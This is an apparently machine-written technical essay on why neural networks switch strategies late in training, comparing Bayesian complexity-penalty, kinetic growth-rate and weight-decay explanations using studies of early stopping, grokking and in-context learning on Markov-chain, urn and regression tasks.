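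The match becomes exact if the penalty can differ between directions. Ali and colleagues showed that the weights gradient flow reaches at time t minimize the loss plus a quadratic penalty. In a direction of curvature s, the penalty's strength is s/(exp(st) − 1), which gives the last column of the table. The weights when training stops are therefore also the exact Bayesian estimate under a Gaussian prior that depends on the inputs and the stopping time. A prior may reasonably depend on the inputs, but it is much stranger for it to loosen as training continues on the same data.

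This loosening distinguishes early stopping from a real penalty. If training continues, a real penalty keeps the weights at the penalized minimum, whereas an apparent penalty caused by early stopping shrinks to zero and the weights reach the unpenalized fit.

### Estimating a penalty from trained weights

Slow growth can easily be mistaken for a complexity penalty, as one method for estimating penalties shows. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that a network's final weights minimize the loss plus some unknown penalty. There, the gradient of the penalty must cancel the gradient of the loss, so measuring the loss gradient gives the penalty's strength. They applied the method to a linear regression with 1,000 examples and 10 inputs, trained without a penalty and stopped after 500 steps. The method still found a quadratic penalty.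 When they retrained with that penalty and without early stopping, they got the same weights.

Rudoler and colleagues acknowledge that such a match does not mean the original training used the estimated penalty. Tracking the estimate over time is more informative. When they fitted a single penalty strength at successive steps, it decayed as the theory of early stopping predicts.

A simple penalty does not describe every training technique. For dropout, which switches off random units during training, Rudoler and colleagues found that a ridge penalty accounted for only a small part of the remaining loss gradient. Retraining with the fitted penalty instead of dropout also did not reproduce the original networks' test performance.

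Early stopping and ridge are not interchangeable even in linear regression. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that the risk of early-stopped gradient descent is always within a constant factor of ridge's or lower, whereas ridge's risk can be higher by a factor that grows with the number of examples, even at its best λ. The top row of the table suggests why, since ridge still shrinks a direction by 9% when early stopping has almost completely learned it. A constant factor can matter too, as *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that the best explicit penalty can be nearly statistically efficient in cases where the best early stopping cannot.

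The guarantees are looser outside linear regression. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for all smooth convex losses, the weights under the two methods differ in norm by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Neural network losses are not convex, so this result does not cover late switches.

The optimizer also affects which penalty early stopping resembles. *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (2025) notes that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, behaves like a penalty on the weights' absolute values. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the link between gradient descent and ridge to a broader family of optimizers, each with its own penalty. An apparent preference for simplicity may therefore only reflect what a particular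 optimizer learns slowly.

### Exponential competition and Bayes' rule

Early stopping can explain a delay but not a switch, because the directions in linear regression do not compete. Suppose instead that an early strategy has strength A and a late strategy has strength B, and that each grows at a constant percentage rate. Then

log(B/A) at time t = log(B/A) at the start + (growth rate of B − growth rate of A)·t.

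A Bayesian comparing two fixed solutions would write

log posterior odds after n samples = log prior odds + (loss gap per sample)·n.

Slow growth and a complexity penalty follow the same equation. If the late strategy starts at one millionth of the early one's strength and grows faster by 0.002 per step, the log ratio starts at −13.8 and reaches zero near step 6,900. A prior that penalizes the late solution by 13.8 nats, combined with a loss gap of 0.002 nats per sample, gives a crossing near sample 6,900. If the network sees one new sample per step, the two curves are identical, and the late strategy's share rises from 10% to 90% between about steps 5,800 and 8,000.

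The agreement holds for any number of strategies. A strategy's share is its strength divided by the total strength of all strategies. Each step multiplies every share by the exponential of that strategy's growth rate, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Bayes' rule updates probabilities in the same way, with the likelihood of the new data in place of the growth factor. The continuous version is the replicator equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how the shares of competing types change in a population. The same algebra applies to hypotheses, bacteria and circuits, so a curve of this form cannot show that a network is weighing evidence.

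Gradient descent can produce exponential growth because networks multiply weights together. Suppose a strategy's strength is the product of two equal weights, one in each of two layers. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a strategy that starts small grows slowly at first, and its strength grows exponentially as long as the error signal stays constant. A starting strength of one in a million requires only two weights of 0.001. With a single layer, the gradient does not depend on the strategy's strength, and growth follows the early-stopping formula. With three layers, growth is faster than exponential. Growth therefore matches Bayes' rule exactly only under fairly special conditions.

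Bayesian formulas also appear in training for a different algebraic reason. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, considers a loss that takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentiated scores. The gradient on each score equals in size that score's share of the sum. If the scores measure distances to the components of a statistical mixture, this share is the posterior probability that the corresponding component produced the input. Oursland notes that the identity is classical and purely algebraic, and that ordinary classification and attention contain it. It does not show that a late switch is Bayesian, because the posterior is over components for a single input rather than over whole solutions given all the training data.

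### Falling rates and saturation

Growth rates rarely stay constant, because the error signal weakens as the loss falls. Suppose the difference between the two growth rates falls as a power of time, δ·t^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. By time t, the log ratio has then risen by

δ·t^(1−α)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a strategy that starts at one millionth of its competitor's strength overtakes it near step 4,800. The exponent α affects how much the delay depends on the starting ratio. Lowering that ratio from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles the switch time under constant rates but quadruples it when α = 0.5.

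This formula also has a Bayesian reading, in which evidence grows as a power of training time, as in the formula that Wurgaft and colleagues fit to their networks. But for a literal posterior over fixed solutions, evidence from independent samples grows in proportion to the number of samples. An exponent below one therefore needs an explanation, and a weakening error signal is an obvious candidate.

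If α is greater than 1, the total gain is finite, and a strategy that starts too far behind never takes over. This could be why Carroll and colleagues' networks with 362 or more tasks never moved to the memorizing predictor, but that is only a conjecture.

A more important departure from constant rates is that the fast strategy stops growing once it has removed most of the error. The late strategy then only needs to keep growing, even if it never grows faster than the fast one did.

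Suppose two strategies both start at a strength of one millionth. The fast one grows exponentially at a rate of 0.02 per step and levels off at a strength of 1 near step 690. The slow one grows at a rate of 0.002 per step and reaches 1 near step 6,900. The log of the ratio of slow to fast starts at zero, falls to −12.4 by step 690 and then rises in a straight line. Someone who fitted a line to the rising part and extended it back to the start would infer a prior penalty of 13.8 nats against the slow strategy, even though the two started out equal.

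Measuring the early part of the curve would rule out a fixed prior with a constant loss gap, because under that explanation the log-odds rise from the start. It would not rule out the formula from singular learning theory. With a loss gap of 0.002 and a gap of 1.5 in the local learning coefficient C, that formula also gives log-odds that start near zero, fall until about 750 samples and cross zero near 6,600. Its curve is shallower than the kinetic one, with a minimum of −8.4, and it bends where the kinetic curve is straight. These differences are measurable in principle, but the formula is an approximation for large n, so it is least reliable in the early part of the curve.

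In a real network, saturation also affects the slow strategy. If the fast strategy removes 90% of the error signal, and growth is proportional to that signal, the slow strategy's growth rate drops tenfold. Nguyen and Reddy's model includes this kind of slowdown. Two strategies that start at similar speeds can then end up far apart, because the one slightly ahead reduces the other's error signal.

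Saturation alone would leave two equally strong strategies in an equal mixture. For the network to switch fully, the late strategy must end up with an advantage, as in the simulation by Varma and colleagues, or something must erode the early strategy, such as the weight penalty in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

### Competing algorithms on Markov chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed picture of such a competition in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had 10 states and its own table of transition probabilities. For each network, they drew a fixed list of between 4 and 2,048 chains and generated fresh sequences of 512 states from them throughout training. They tested the networks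 on chains from the list and on new ones.

Park and colleagues describe the networks' behaviour with four algorithms. Each counts either single states or pairs of neighbouring states, then uses the counts either to estimate the chain directly or to find similar chains among the memorized ones. The late switch involves the two algorithms that count pairs. Bigram inference estimates the transition probabilities from the sequence alone, so it also works on new chains. Bigram retrieval uses the pairs to find the best-matching training chains and predicts from their memorized tables, which works better on the training chains but worse on new ones. Both algorithms perform Bayesian inference about the input sequence, but this is not evidence for or against the idea that training itself resembles Bayesian inference.

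With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps and then rose again, while the error on training chains kept falling. Park and colleagues fitted each network's predictions almost perfectly with a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions. With 64 chains, bigram inference took over first, and after about 1,000 steps bigram retrieval gradually replaced it. When the weights in this average were fitted only on training chains, they also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. Bigram inference faded mainly with 32 to 1,024 chains.

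Park and colleagues argue that bigram retrieval wins because it has a lower training loss, and arrives late because the network learns it slowly. But they also write that the better solution emerges later "likely due to its complexity". A workshop abstract on a similar task, *Understanding the Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, likewise suggests that a non-generalizing solution may arise later if its circuit is more complex. Both use complexity to explain slow learning. The fitted weights cannot distinguish slow growth from a complexity penalty, because a weight that rises late is compatible with both.

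Changes to the network's design are more informative. Park and colleagues found that bigram inference appeared considerably later when they replaced their usual rotary positional embeddings, which give a transformer the order of its inputs, with learned ones. They also tried building the latest transition into each input symbol, so that the network no longer needed a special attention pattern to count pairs. The phase in which the network matched chains by counting single states then disappeared. Neither change affects the chains or how well each algorithm predicts them, so neither should have mattered if complexity is a fixed property of an algorithm, such as the length of its shortest description. A complexity measured within a particular network, such as C, could still explain both results.

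Learning speed can also be mistaken for an effect of network size. When Park and colleagues trained networks of different sizes for 10,000 steps each, only the larger ones appeared to learn to generalize to new chains. But larger networks learn more per step. When every network instead received the same total amount of computation, the size threshold disappeared, and smaller networks developed bigram inference more reliably. At equal computation, a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains (1,024) for bigram inference to appear. Park and colleagues conclude that retrieval becomes relatively faster in larger networks.

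### Two speeds within one network

In grokking, the competition may be between parts of the network rather than between whole strategies. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (*Two Speeds of Learning*, 2026) divide a network into an encoder, which turns the input into an internal representation, and a readout, the final layer, which turns that representation into scores. On their account, the readout quickly adapts to the training examples while the encoder slowly builds features that generalize, so test accuracy rises only once those features are good enough.

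They tested this on addition modulo 113, composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, in which the answer depends on three unknown bits out of 40. For each task they trained a transformer and a simpler feed-forward network, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They measured the quality of the representation by its critical dimension. This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions into which one can randomly project the representation and still separate the classes with a flat boundary at least half the time. A lower value means the classes are better separated.

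The critical dimension fell throughout training, whereas it should have stayed flat until the switch if the features were nearly fixed until then. Depending on the task and architecture, roughly 20–80% of the total drop on training examples, and 5–50% on test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise. This agrees with the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues observed, but the measure requires no knowledge of the circuit. At the low end of the test range, however, nearly all the drop came during or after the switch.

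For the readout, Chou and colleagues measured how well the representation's geometry matched the labels, which indicates how quickly a fresh readout could start to learn from it. Before the switch, the match was much better on training examples than on test examples. In their permutation composition example, this gap peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank towards zero as the network generalized. The gap was much smaller in networks that did not grok.

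The measurements fit a kinetic explanation but do not separate the effect of speed from that of norm pressure. Every grokking run used weight decay, with λ = 1 for modular addition and permutations. Most of the comparison networks also differed from the grokking runs in several ways. For permutations, the transformer that did not grok had a λ of 0.01 instead of 1, a final layer that started at a tenth of the size, a learning rate ten times as high, and 75% of the data instead of 40%. Any of these changes could have removed the delay. Chou and colleagues also infer speed from how their measures change during training, so they have no separately measured growth rate to predict the switch time from.

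Not every delay comes from slow growth. Chou and colleagues also re-examined a grokking example from *Omnigrok*, in which a network starts with unusually large weights and learns to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images. During the delay, the network's representation got worse, and its final test accuracy was only about 80%. With normal starting weights and 10,000 images, neither the delay nor the deterioration occurred.

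### Changing the starting size and the growth rate

The kinetic and Bayesian formulas can fit the same curve, but an experimenter can change the kinetic formula's starting size and growth rate for a strategy without changing the data or the prior, so the posterior odds stay the same.

In the example with saturation, making the slow strategy ten times as strong at the start, without changing the fast one, should make the switch happen about 1,150 steps earlier, at step 5,750 instead of 6,900. Doubling the slow strategy's growth rate should halve the switch time to about 3,450 steps. If the 13.8 nats were a prior penalty, neither change should move the switch.

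Early stopping allows a similar test. If each direction in the table has its own learning rate, inversely proportional to its curvature, gradient flow learns all three directions at the same speed and the apparent preference for high curvature disappears. The ridge solution does not change, because the learning rates don't affect where the penalized loss has its minimum.

These changes are harder to isolate in a real network. Strategies often share weights, so a higher learning rate for one may speed up the other. Under AdamW, a higher learning rate also strengthens the decay at each step, so λ has to be reduced in proportion to keep the decay the same.

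A Bayesian could also object that the distribution of starting weights is the prior, so changing the starting size changes the prior. An experimenter can meet this objection by keeping the distribution fixed and comparing individual draws from it. By chance, some networks will start with more of the late strategy than others. If growth rates are otherwise equal, the kinetic formula predicts that these networks will switch earlier, by an amount proportional to the logarithm of their head start. Under the Bayesian formula, the draw should not affect when a network switches, because every network has the same prior and sees the same data.

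## Fit the Bayesian formula to training curves and judge the fit

Two studies from 2025 compare the Bayesian explanation with training runs, and both report good agreement. Carroll and colleagues measured the complexity of their trained networks and checked whether transient solutions appeared where the theory predicts. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity without looking inside the network, then fitted a curve to its outputs. The second study reports much closer numerical agreement, but some of its fitted constants describe how fast a network learns, so the fit is not purely Bayesian.

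### Two formulas for the log-odds

Carroll and colleagues start from the free energy of a solution. This is the negative logarithm of the total posterior weight of all the settings around it, leaving out a constant that every solution shares. After n data points it is roughly

n·L + C·log n,

where L is the solution's average loss and C its local learning coefficient. The second term comes from volume. After n data points, only settings whose loss lies within about 1/n of the minimum keep much posterior weight, and by the definition of C their volume shrinks roughly as (1/n)^C. Subtracting the later solution's free energy from the earlier one's gives the log-odds formula introduced earlier:

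n·ΔL − ΔC·log n.

Here ΔL is the loss gap and ΔC the complexity gap.

Suppose ΔC = 10 and ΔL = 0.01. The log-odds fall to −59 at n = 1,000, then rise and cross zero near n = 9,100. Halving the loss gap ΔL delays the switch to about n = 19,800, roughly 2.2 times the original switch time.

Wurgaft and colleagues use a different formula:

γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK^β.

N is the amount of training, measured in steps. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements a predictor, and ΔK^β is log 2 times the difference between the two values of K^β. An ideal Bayesian uses all the information in every example, whereas a neural network's loss tends to fall only as a power of N. The formula therefore replaces the number of examples with a smaller effective number, γ·N^(1−α). The complexity penalty does not depend on N.

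In this compression formula, halving the loss gap multiplies the switch time by 2^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0.5, the factor is 4, nearly twice the effect in the free-energy formula. With α = 0.1, the factor is 2.16, so varying only the loss gap in an experiment would hardly distinguish the two formulas. The formulas also differ at the start, because the compression log-odds begin at −ΔK^β and never dip.

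*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) applies a free-energy formula to grokking and solves for the crossing with the Lambert W function. It describes a loss term that favours memorization at first and a logarithmic complexity term that dominates as n grows. But with a fixed loss gap, the large-n crossing moves the odds towards the more accurate memorizing solution, which is the reverse of grokking. The odds would move towards the generalizing solution only if its loss kept falling as n grew.

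### Complexity measured in trained networks

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on linear regression. Each sequence held 16 noisy examples of a rule with eight coefficients. Each run drew its rules from a fixed list of between one and 32,768, except for one run that drew a new rule for every sequence. Longer lists included all the rules in the shorter ones, and every run started from the same random weights, so the runs differed little apart from the number of rules. Each run trained for 150,000 steps, with 1,024 new sequences per step.

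They expected that with very few tasks, the memorizing predictor would have both lower loss and lower complexity than the generalizing one, so the network would go straight to it. With more tasks, memorizing would be more accurate but also more complex, so the network would approach the generalizing predictor first and leave it later. With very many tasks, the loss gap would be so small and the complexity gap so large that no switch would happen during the run.

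Performance on new tasks peaked at about step 2,600 for networks trained on 16 tasks and at step 14,700 for those trained on 128. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks ended up between the two predictors, and their loss was still falling very slowly when training stopped.

Carroll and colleagues also projected the outputs of all runs onto a few shared axes, so that they could follow the switch without naming the two predictors in advance. The second axis separated the two predictors, and runs with intermediate task diversity bent towards the generalizing one before turning away. Random walks can produce similar bends under this method, but Carroll and colleagues trust the result because performance on new tasks changed direction at the same time.

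Other researchers had already seen a transient generalizing solution in this task, so reproducing it was a weak test of the theory. Carroll and colleagues ran a stronger test by measuring C. They let the weights of each trained network wander at random near their final values and recorded how much the loss rose on average. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate of C.

Among networks that ended up memorizing, the estimates rose with task diversity. As predicted, they overtook the estimate for the generalizing solution at about the task diversity where transience begins. The loss gap between the two ideal predictors also shrank as task diversity increased.

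Above 32 tasks, however, the estimates of C stopped rising, even though a longer list of tasks should take more to store. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that their networks may only partly implement the memorizing predictor. The estimates may also be unreliable because the sampling had not settled for the final networks with few tasks, which are among those used to represent the memorizing predictor. If the plateau is real, the continued rise in switch time from 32 to 128 tasks must come from the shrinking loss gap alone, or from the smaller terms the formula omits.

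They also estimated C throughout training. At some of the lower intermediate task diversities, C jumped around when the network left the generalizing predictor. At the higher ones, the jump was weaker or absent, perhaps because the general fall in C seen in every run at that stage hid it.

This test is qualitative. Carroll and colleagues did not put their measured gaps into the formula to predict the step at which a network would switch. They also could not measure the memorizing solution's complexity at 362 tasks or more, because no network trained on that many tasks ended at that solution.

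### Complexity estimated by compression

Wurgaft and colleagues used three tasks. In the simplest, the network receives a series of balls drawn from one of many urns and predicts the type of the next ball. The memorizing predictor infers which of the known urns the balls probably came from. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type seen so far and adds one to each count. The other two tasks were linear regression and a classification task in which the network can either recall an item's label or copy it from the input.

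To estimate K, they wrote each predictor as a Python program and bundled it with the data it needs, which for the memorizing predictor includes the whole list of tasks. They compressed each bundle with four standard tools and took the smallest size.

Wurgaft and colleagues then made maps of the networks' behaviour, each covering many points during 11 training runs that differed in task diversity, from 4 to 4,096 tasks. At each point, the formula gives a probability for each of the two predictors, and the predicted output is the average of the predictors weighted by those probabilities. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' outputs on 80% of each map and held back the other 20%.

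Across 72 maps that varied the task, input length and network width, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in regression (R² = 0.97). Mean agreement in classification was 0.92, and the mean rank correlation in the urn task was 0.97. The probability of the memorizing predictor correlated at 0.98 or more with a separate measure of how close the network's outputs were to that predictor. The formula also uses fewer fitted numbers than Park and colleagues' method, which fits separate weights at every point and would need more than 900 numbers for many of these maps, by Wurgaft and colleagues' count.

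The scores still overstate how difficult the test was. Over most of a map, the network closely resembles one predictor or the other, so any formula that puts the boundary in roughly the right place will score well. Where the boundary lies and how it moves are more informative than the scores.

The formula correctly predicts that switch time grows faster than proportionally with task diversity, although Wurgaft and colleagues had not fitted this growth directly. They had to train for 2 million steps to look for a switch with 256 tasks, and for 10 million with 512. But the last two switch times they measured departed from the predicted curve. They attributed this to their learning-rate schedule, whose effect appeared to wear off during long training.

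They had introduced that schedule because of another mismatch. At a constant learning rate, the S-shaped curves levelled off before the network had fully adopted the memorizing predictor, whereas in the formula that predictor's share rises to one. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some runs closer to the formula. But in regression this worked with 500 warm-up steps, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value, and failed with 5,000, a difference the formula does not explain.

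The compression estimate also needed a manual correction. In three classification conditions, the code for storing a few labels and the code for copying a label compressed to about the same size, but networks trained on few tasks strongly favoured storing. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the copying program by five in those conditions. The formula then fit well, though it still gave memorization too little weight in places. They acknowledge that this shows a limit of their measure. An operation that takes only a few lines of Python can be hard for a transformer to implement, and the reverse is also possible.

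### When the switch never comes

Both formulas predict that even Carroll and colleagues' networks with 362 or more tasks would eventually switch, but those networks did not. The reasons Carroll and colleagues suggest for this can be partly checked.

The network is unlikely to run out of room to store the tasks, because a list of 362 tasks with eight coefficients each contains 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million weights. However, using the list may be harder than storing it, and smaller networks did stop switching at slightly lower task diversities.

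Too little training is a more plausible explanation. Carroll and colleagues trained each network on about 154 million sequences, while Wurgaft and colleagues used 640 million for their run with 512 urns. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, the outputs were still getting closer to both predictors during 100,000 steps of training, and were approaching the memorizing one faster. But Carroll and colleagues note that near the threshold, performance on new tasks peaked at around step 30,000, which left most of the run for a switch to happen.

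The network may also become less able to change. The general fall in C came at roughly the stage of training when networks near the threshold would have begun to switch. An earlier study of similar networks found that many weights collapsed towards zero during such a fall, which could make later changes difficult.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence of a true capacity limit in the Markov-chain task that Park and colleagues had used. They measured how long a network kept the generalizing solution that counts pairs of states before its training loss fell below the lowest loss that solution can achieve. This time grew so steeply with the number of chains that their fitted curve reaches infinity at about 7,000 chains. Extrapolating the share of chains that the networks memorized gave a similar limit of about 5,000.

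To locate the bottleneck, they built a stripped-down version of the memorizing circuit. The limit dropped tenfold when they removed one hidden layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions. Adding layers to the part that identifies the chain made little difference. So a network may identify a task but still fail to retrieve the right answer for it.

A Bayesian formula can include a capacity limit if ΔL is the loss gap that the network can achieve, rather than the gap between ideal predictors. As that gap closes, the switch time goes to infinity. Gibson and colleagues found that the interval grew roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the limit. If the achievable gap closes in proportion to that distance, the compression formula gives an inverse square when α = 0.5, while the free-energy formula gives a power only slightly above one. This would favour the compression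 formula over the free-energy formula, but a kinetic formula with the same slowdown also gives an inverse square. If the gap instead closed as the square of the distance, the compression formula would give an inverse square even with α = 0.

### What the fitted constants absorb

An ideal Bayesian who used compressed size as a prior would have α = 0 and β = γ = 1, leaving no parameters to fit. This version fails in Wurgaft and colleagues' ablations. Without α, the formula predicts memorization much too early, and without β, it penalizes complexity much too sharply.

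The value of β strongly affects how abrupt the predicted switch is. Suppose the memorizing program compresses to 100,000 bits and the generalizing one to 5,000. With β = 1, the penalty is about 66,000 nats. When α = 0, the share of the later solution climbs from 10% to 90% over a period equal to 4.4 times the switch time, divided by the penalty. That is less than 0.01% of the switch time, so the change would look instantaneous. With β = 0.3, the penalty is only 13 nats and the change takes about a third of the switch time. Real networks change gradually, so the fit has to shrink the penalty. Compression therefore determines which predictor counts as more complex and how the difference grows with the list of tasks, but the training curves determine how much that difference matters.

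The constants α and γ set how fast training turns into evidence. A growth rate that shrinks as the loss falls produces the same power of N (see the section on slow growth), so anything that slows learning can look like inefficient use of evidence in the fit.

In deriving γ, Wurgaft and colleagues obtain the effective number of examples by dividing the total loss reduction during training by the predictor's loss. If they used each predictor's own loss, it would cancel against the same loss in the evidence term. Both predictors would then have equal evidence, and the formula would never predict a switch. The formula avoids this by using a single γ for both predictors. In practice, γ converts training steps into evidence, and its value can only be found by fitting.

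Even β may partly reflect kinetics. Wurgaft and colleagues found that it falls exponentially as the network gets wider, and suggest that the complexity penalty is weaker in larger models. But Park and colleagues' experiments showed that larger networks also learn more per step, and a wider network that memorizes faster would give a lower β when the fit compares networks at the same number of steps. Repeating the fit at equal computation would show how much of the trend remains.

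The formula also doesn't fit the start of the curve. It favours the generalizing predictor before any training, which would mean that an untrained network generalizes. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by starting the comparison only when some mixture of the two predictors describes the network well, using a cutoff they chose by rule of thumb. That is reasonable, since neither predictor describes an untrained network. But it leaves out the early part of the curve, where a fixed prior differs most from a race between strategies that start out equal.

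### A fair comparison with a kinetic curve

Fitting a single training run cannot distinguish between the explanations. With task diversity fixed, the Bayesian formula reduces to a·N^(1−α) − b, which has three adjustable numbers, and a kinetic formula with a weakening growth rate has the same form. The two can differ only when the same constants must fit many runs. The Bayesian formula then relates a to the loss gap and b to the compressed size, and a kinetic alternative needs equally specific rules.

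A simple competing kinetic model gives the memorizing strategy the same initial handicap for every list. The strategy's growth rate is inversely proportional to the number of tasks, because each task comes up less often in a longer list. With an exponent α for the slowdown, this model also has three constants. It predicts that the switch time grows as the number of tasks to the power 1/(1−α), so with α = 0.5, doubling the list quadruples the switch time. A kinetic model without a complexity penalty can therefore produce faster-than-proportional growth, the compression formula's most striking prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues' ablations compare their formula with reduced versions of itself, so they cannot show whether it would fit better than such a model.

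Models with the same number of constants can still differ in flexibility, since an exponent can bend a curve in ways that a multiplier cannot. A researcher could check for this by generating artificial curves from each model, adding realistic noise and fitting both models to all of them. If the Bayesian formula often fits kinetic curves better than the kinetic model does, its success on real networks is little evidence for the Bayesian explanation.

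The way the data are split also affects how hard the test is. Wurgaft and colleagues held back a fifth of the points on each map, but if those points are scattered, most have neighbours from the same training run, and predicting them is mostly filling gaps. A harder test would be to fit the formula to runs with up to 64 tasks and predict the whole curve for 256. Checkpoints from one run also resemble each other closely, so a map with hundreds of points contains only 11 more or less independent curves.

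Researchers could also fix some constants in advance. The compression formula assumes that the training loss falls as a power of N with exponent α, so they could estimate α from the loss curve instead of fitting it to the network's choice of predictor. They could estimate β at one network width and keep it for the others, as long as the theory treats it as a property of the task. In the free-energy formula, C and the losses can be measured, so researchers would only have to settle what n counts.

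*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) comes closest to a theory without fitted constants. It covers the urn task, with topics in place of urns and words in place of balls, and concerns how much data a learner needs rather than how long it has to train. An ideal Bayesian learner that must estimate each topic's word frequencies has an extra loss per word of about the number of unknown frequencies divided by twice the number of training words. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, there are 15,872 unknowns, so the extra loss after a million training words is about 0.008 nats per word. Learning the generalizing rule requires estimating only about 1,000 numbers, however many topics there are, so it takes much less data.

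The extra loss from having to learn the topics, summed over the training documents, is half the number of unknowns times the logarithm of the number of documents. This is the C·log n term again, with C calculated from the task beforehand. One-layer transformers trained on collections of different sizes followed both predicted scales. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning must eventually be replaced as the collection grows, unless something limits the network's size or training. They do not prove that their argument about the generalizing rule applies to transformers, and they leave the dynamics of training as an open question.

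They found that the data needed to memorize the topics grow in proportion to the number of topics, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that training time grows faster than proportionally in the same task. The difference may be kinetic, coming from how networks train rather than from how much evidence the data contain. The two studies used different networks and training methods, so a direct test would have to vary both the size of the collection and the length of training in one experiment.

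The most demanding comparison uses behaviour that the formula wasn't fitted to. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and tested their formula on tasks from the training list, and name new tasks as an important next step. The order in which a network memorizes individual tasks would also be a good test. A two-predictor formula applies one probability to the whole list, so the network should switch on every task at once. But Gibson and colleagues found that when the list has more than roughly 250 chains, the share that a network would eventually memorize falls steadily as the list grows, so some networks memorize only part of it. A kinetic model easily accommodates this if each task has its own growth rate, whereas a Bayesian model would need many more than two hypotheses.

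### Optimal behaviour and the mechanism behind it

Wurgaft and colleagues reply to much of this with rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains a learner's behaviour as the best response to its environment, given its goal and limitations. A biologist can predict how long a bird should feed at one bush before flying to the next without knowing anything about its brain. Similarly, the formula describes which predictor a limited learner should favour without specifying how gradient descent produces that preference. On this view, a kinetic account supplies the mechanism, so the two explanations need not compete. The researchers are not in opposing camps either, since Gautam Reddy co-authored the compression formula and two of the kinetic studies.

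The reply has some force, because late switches appear in the urn task even in one-layer transformers, which never form the copying circuit that explains in-context learning in other tasks. An account based on that circuit therefore cannot explain every late switch, but one based on a trade-off between loss and complexity might.

But almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of constraints, so a claim of optimality explains little if researchers infer the constraints from the behaviour they want to explain. Wurgaft and colleagues base theirs on well-documented tendencies for loss to fall as a power of training and for networks to learn simple functions first. These tendencies independently support the general form of the formula, but not the values of α, β and γ, which determine when the switch happens.

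Gibson and colleagues slowed only the circuit that generalizes from pairs of states, by scaling down the gradient on one part of its attention. Networks normally need at least about 94 chains to develop this circuit instead of going straight to memorization. Slowing the circuit roughly doubled that threshold, even though the data, the architecture, the loss at every weight setting and the complexity of every solution stayed the same. In a second experiment, they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This result is harder to interpret, because providing the identity also makes the memorizing solution simpler.

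The threshold concerns which solution forms first, not when a late switch happens, so the result does not directly refute a Bayesian account of the switch time. Still, if their constants are fixed beforehand, neither Bayesian formula predicts any effect from slowing one circuit. Refitting the compression formula could accommodate the change, but probably through a weaker complexity penalty, since γ changes how fast evidence accumulates for both predictors together. The fit would then imply a weaker preference for simplicity, although the experimenters had changed only a learning speed. A defender of rational analysis can count the optimizer's speeds among the learner's constraints, and Wurgaft and colleagues' definition does include the optimization algorithm. In that case the normative account is compatible with the result, but it needs a kinetic theory to specify the constraints.

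## Find out what the switch time counts: samples, steps or weight decay

Researchers usually plot training against the number of steps, but in all three explanations the switch also depends on other training settings. In the Bayesian explanation, the posterior shifts with the number of examples seen, which is the number of steps times the batch size (the number of examples in each step). In the kinetic explanation, a growing strategy advances under gradient descent in proportion to steps times the learning rate η. In the norm-pressure explanation, weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to steps times η times the weight decay coefficient λ. Changing the batch size, η or λ should therefore make the predicted switch times differ.

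### The three clocks

The norm-pressure clock is easiest to work out once the training loss is so low that its gradient is negligible. Each step then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. The squared norm, V, shrinks by the square of that factor, which is roughly 1 − 2ηλ, so after t steps

V = V_start · exp(−2ηλt).

If the network switches when V reaches a threshold, the delay is

log(V_start/V_threshold)/(2ηλ).

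If η = 0.001, λ = 1 and the squared norm has to fall to a quarter of its starting value, the delay is 1.386/0.002, or 693 steps. Halving λ doubles the delay. Starting with a squared norm 16 times the threshold instead of four times also doubles it, because the delay is proportional to the logarithm of that ratio.

The table shows how the switch time T, counted in steps, should respond to five changes. It assumes plain gradient descent, a constant learning rate, new examples at every step and a prior that stays the same when λ changes.

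| Change | Norm pressure | Kinetic | Posterior with a fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ doubled | Half | Same | Little change |
| Batch size doubled | Same | Same | Half |
| η halved | Double | Double | Same |
| η halved and λ doubled | Same | Double | Little change |
| Batch size and η both doubled | Half | Half | Half |

Halving η while doubling λ is a convenient test of norm pressure against kinetics because it leaves the decay per step unchanged. Engineers often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size (bottom row), but this can't distinguish the three clocks because they all predict the same result.

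### Ways to restore the equivalence

A larger batch also makes the gradient less noisy, because it averages over more examples. Noise can affect the timing under any of the explanations, so a switch time that depends on batch size need not have a Bayesian explanation. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, derive such a dependence from the geometry of weight space. In their theory, the memorizing solutions form a shell around a core of generalizing ones, and the delay is the time noisy training takes to reach the core.

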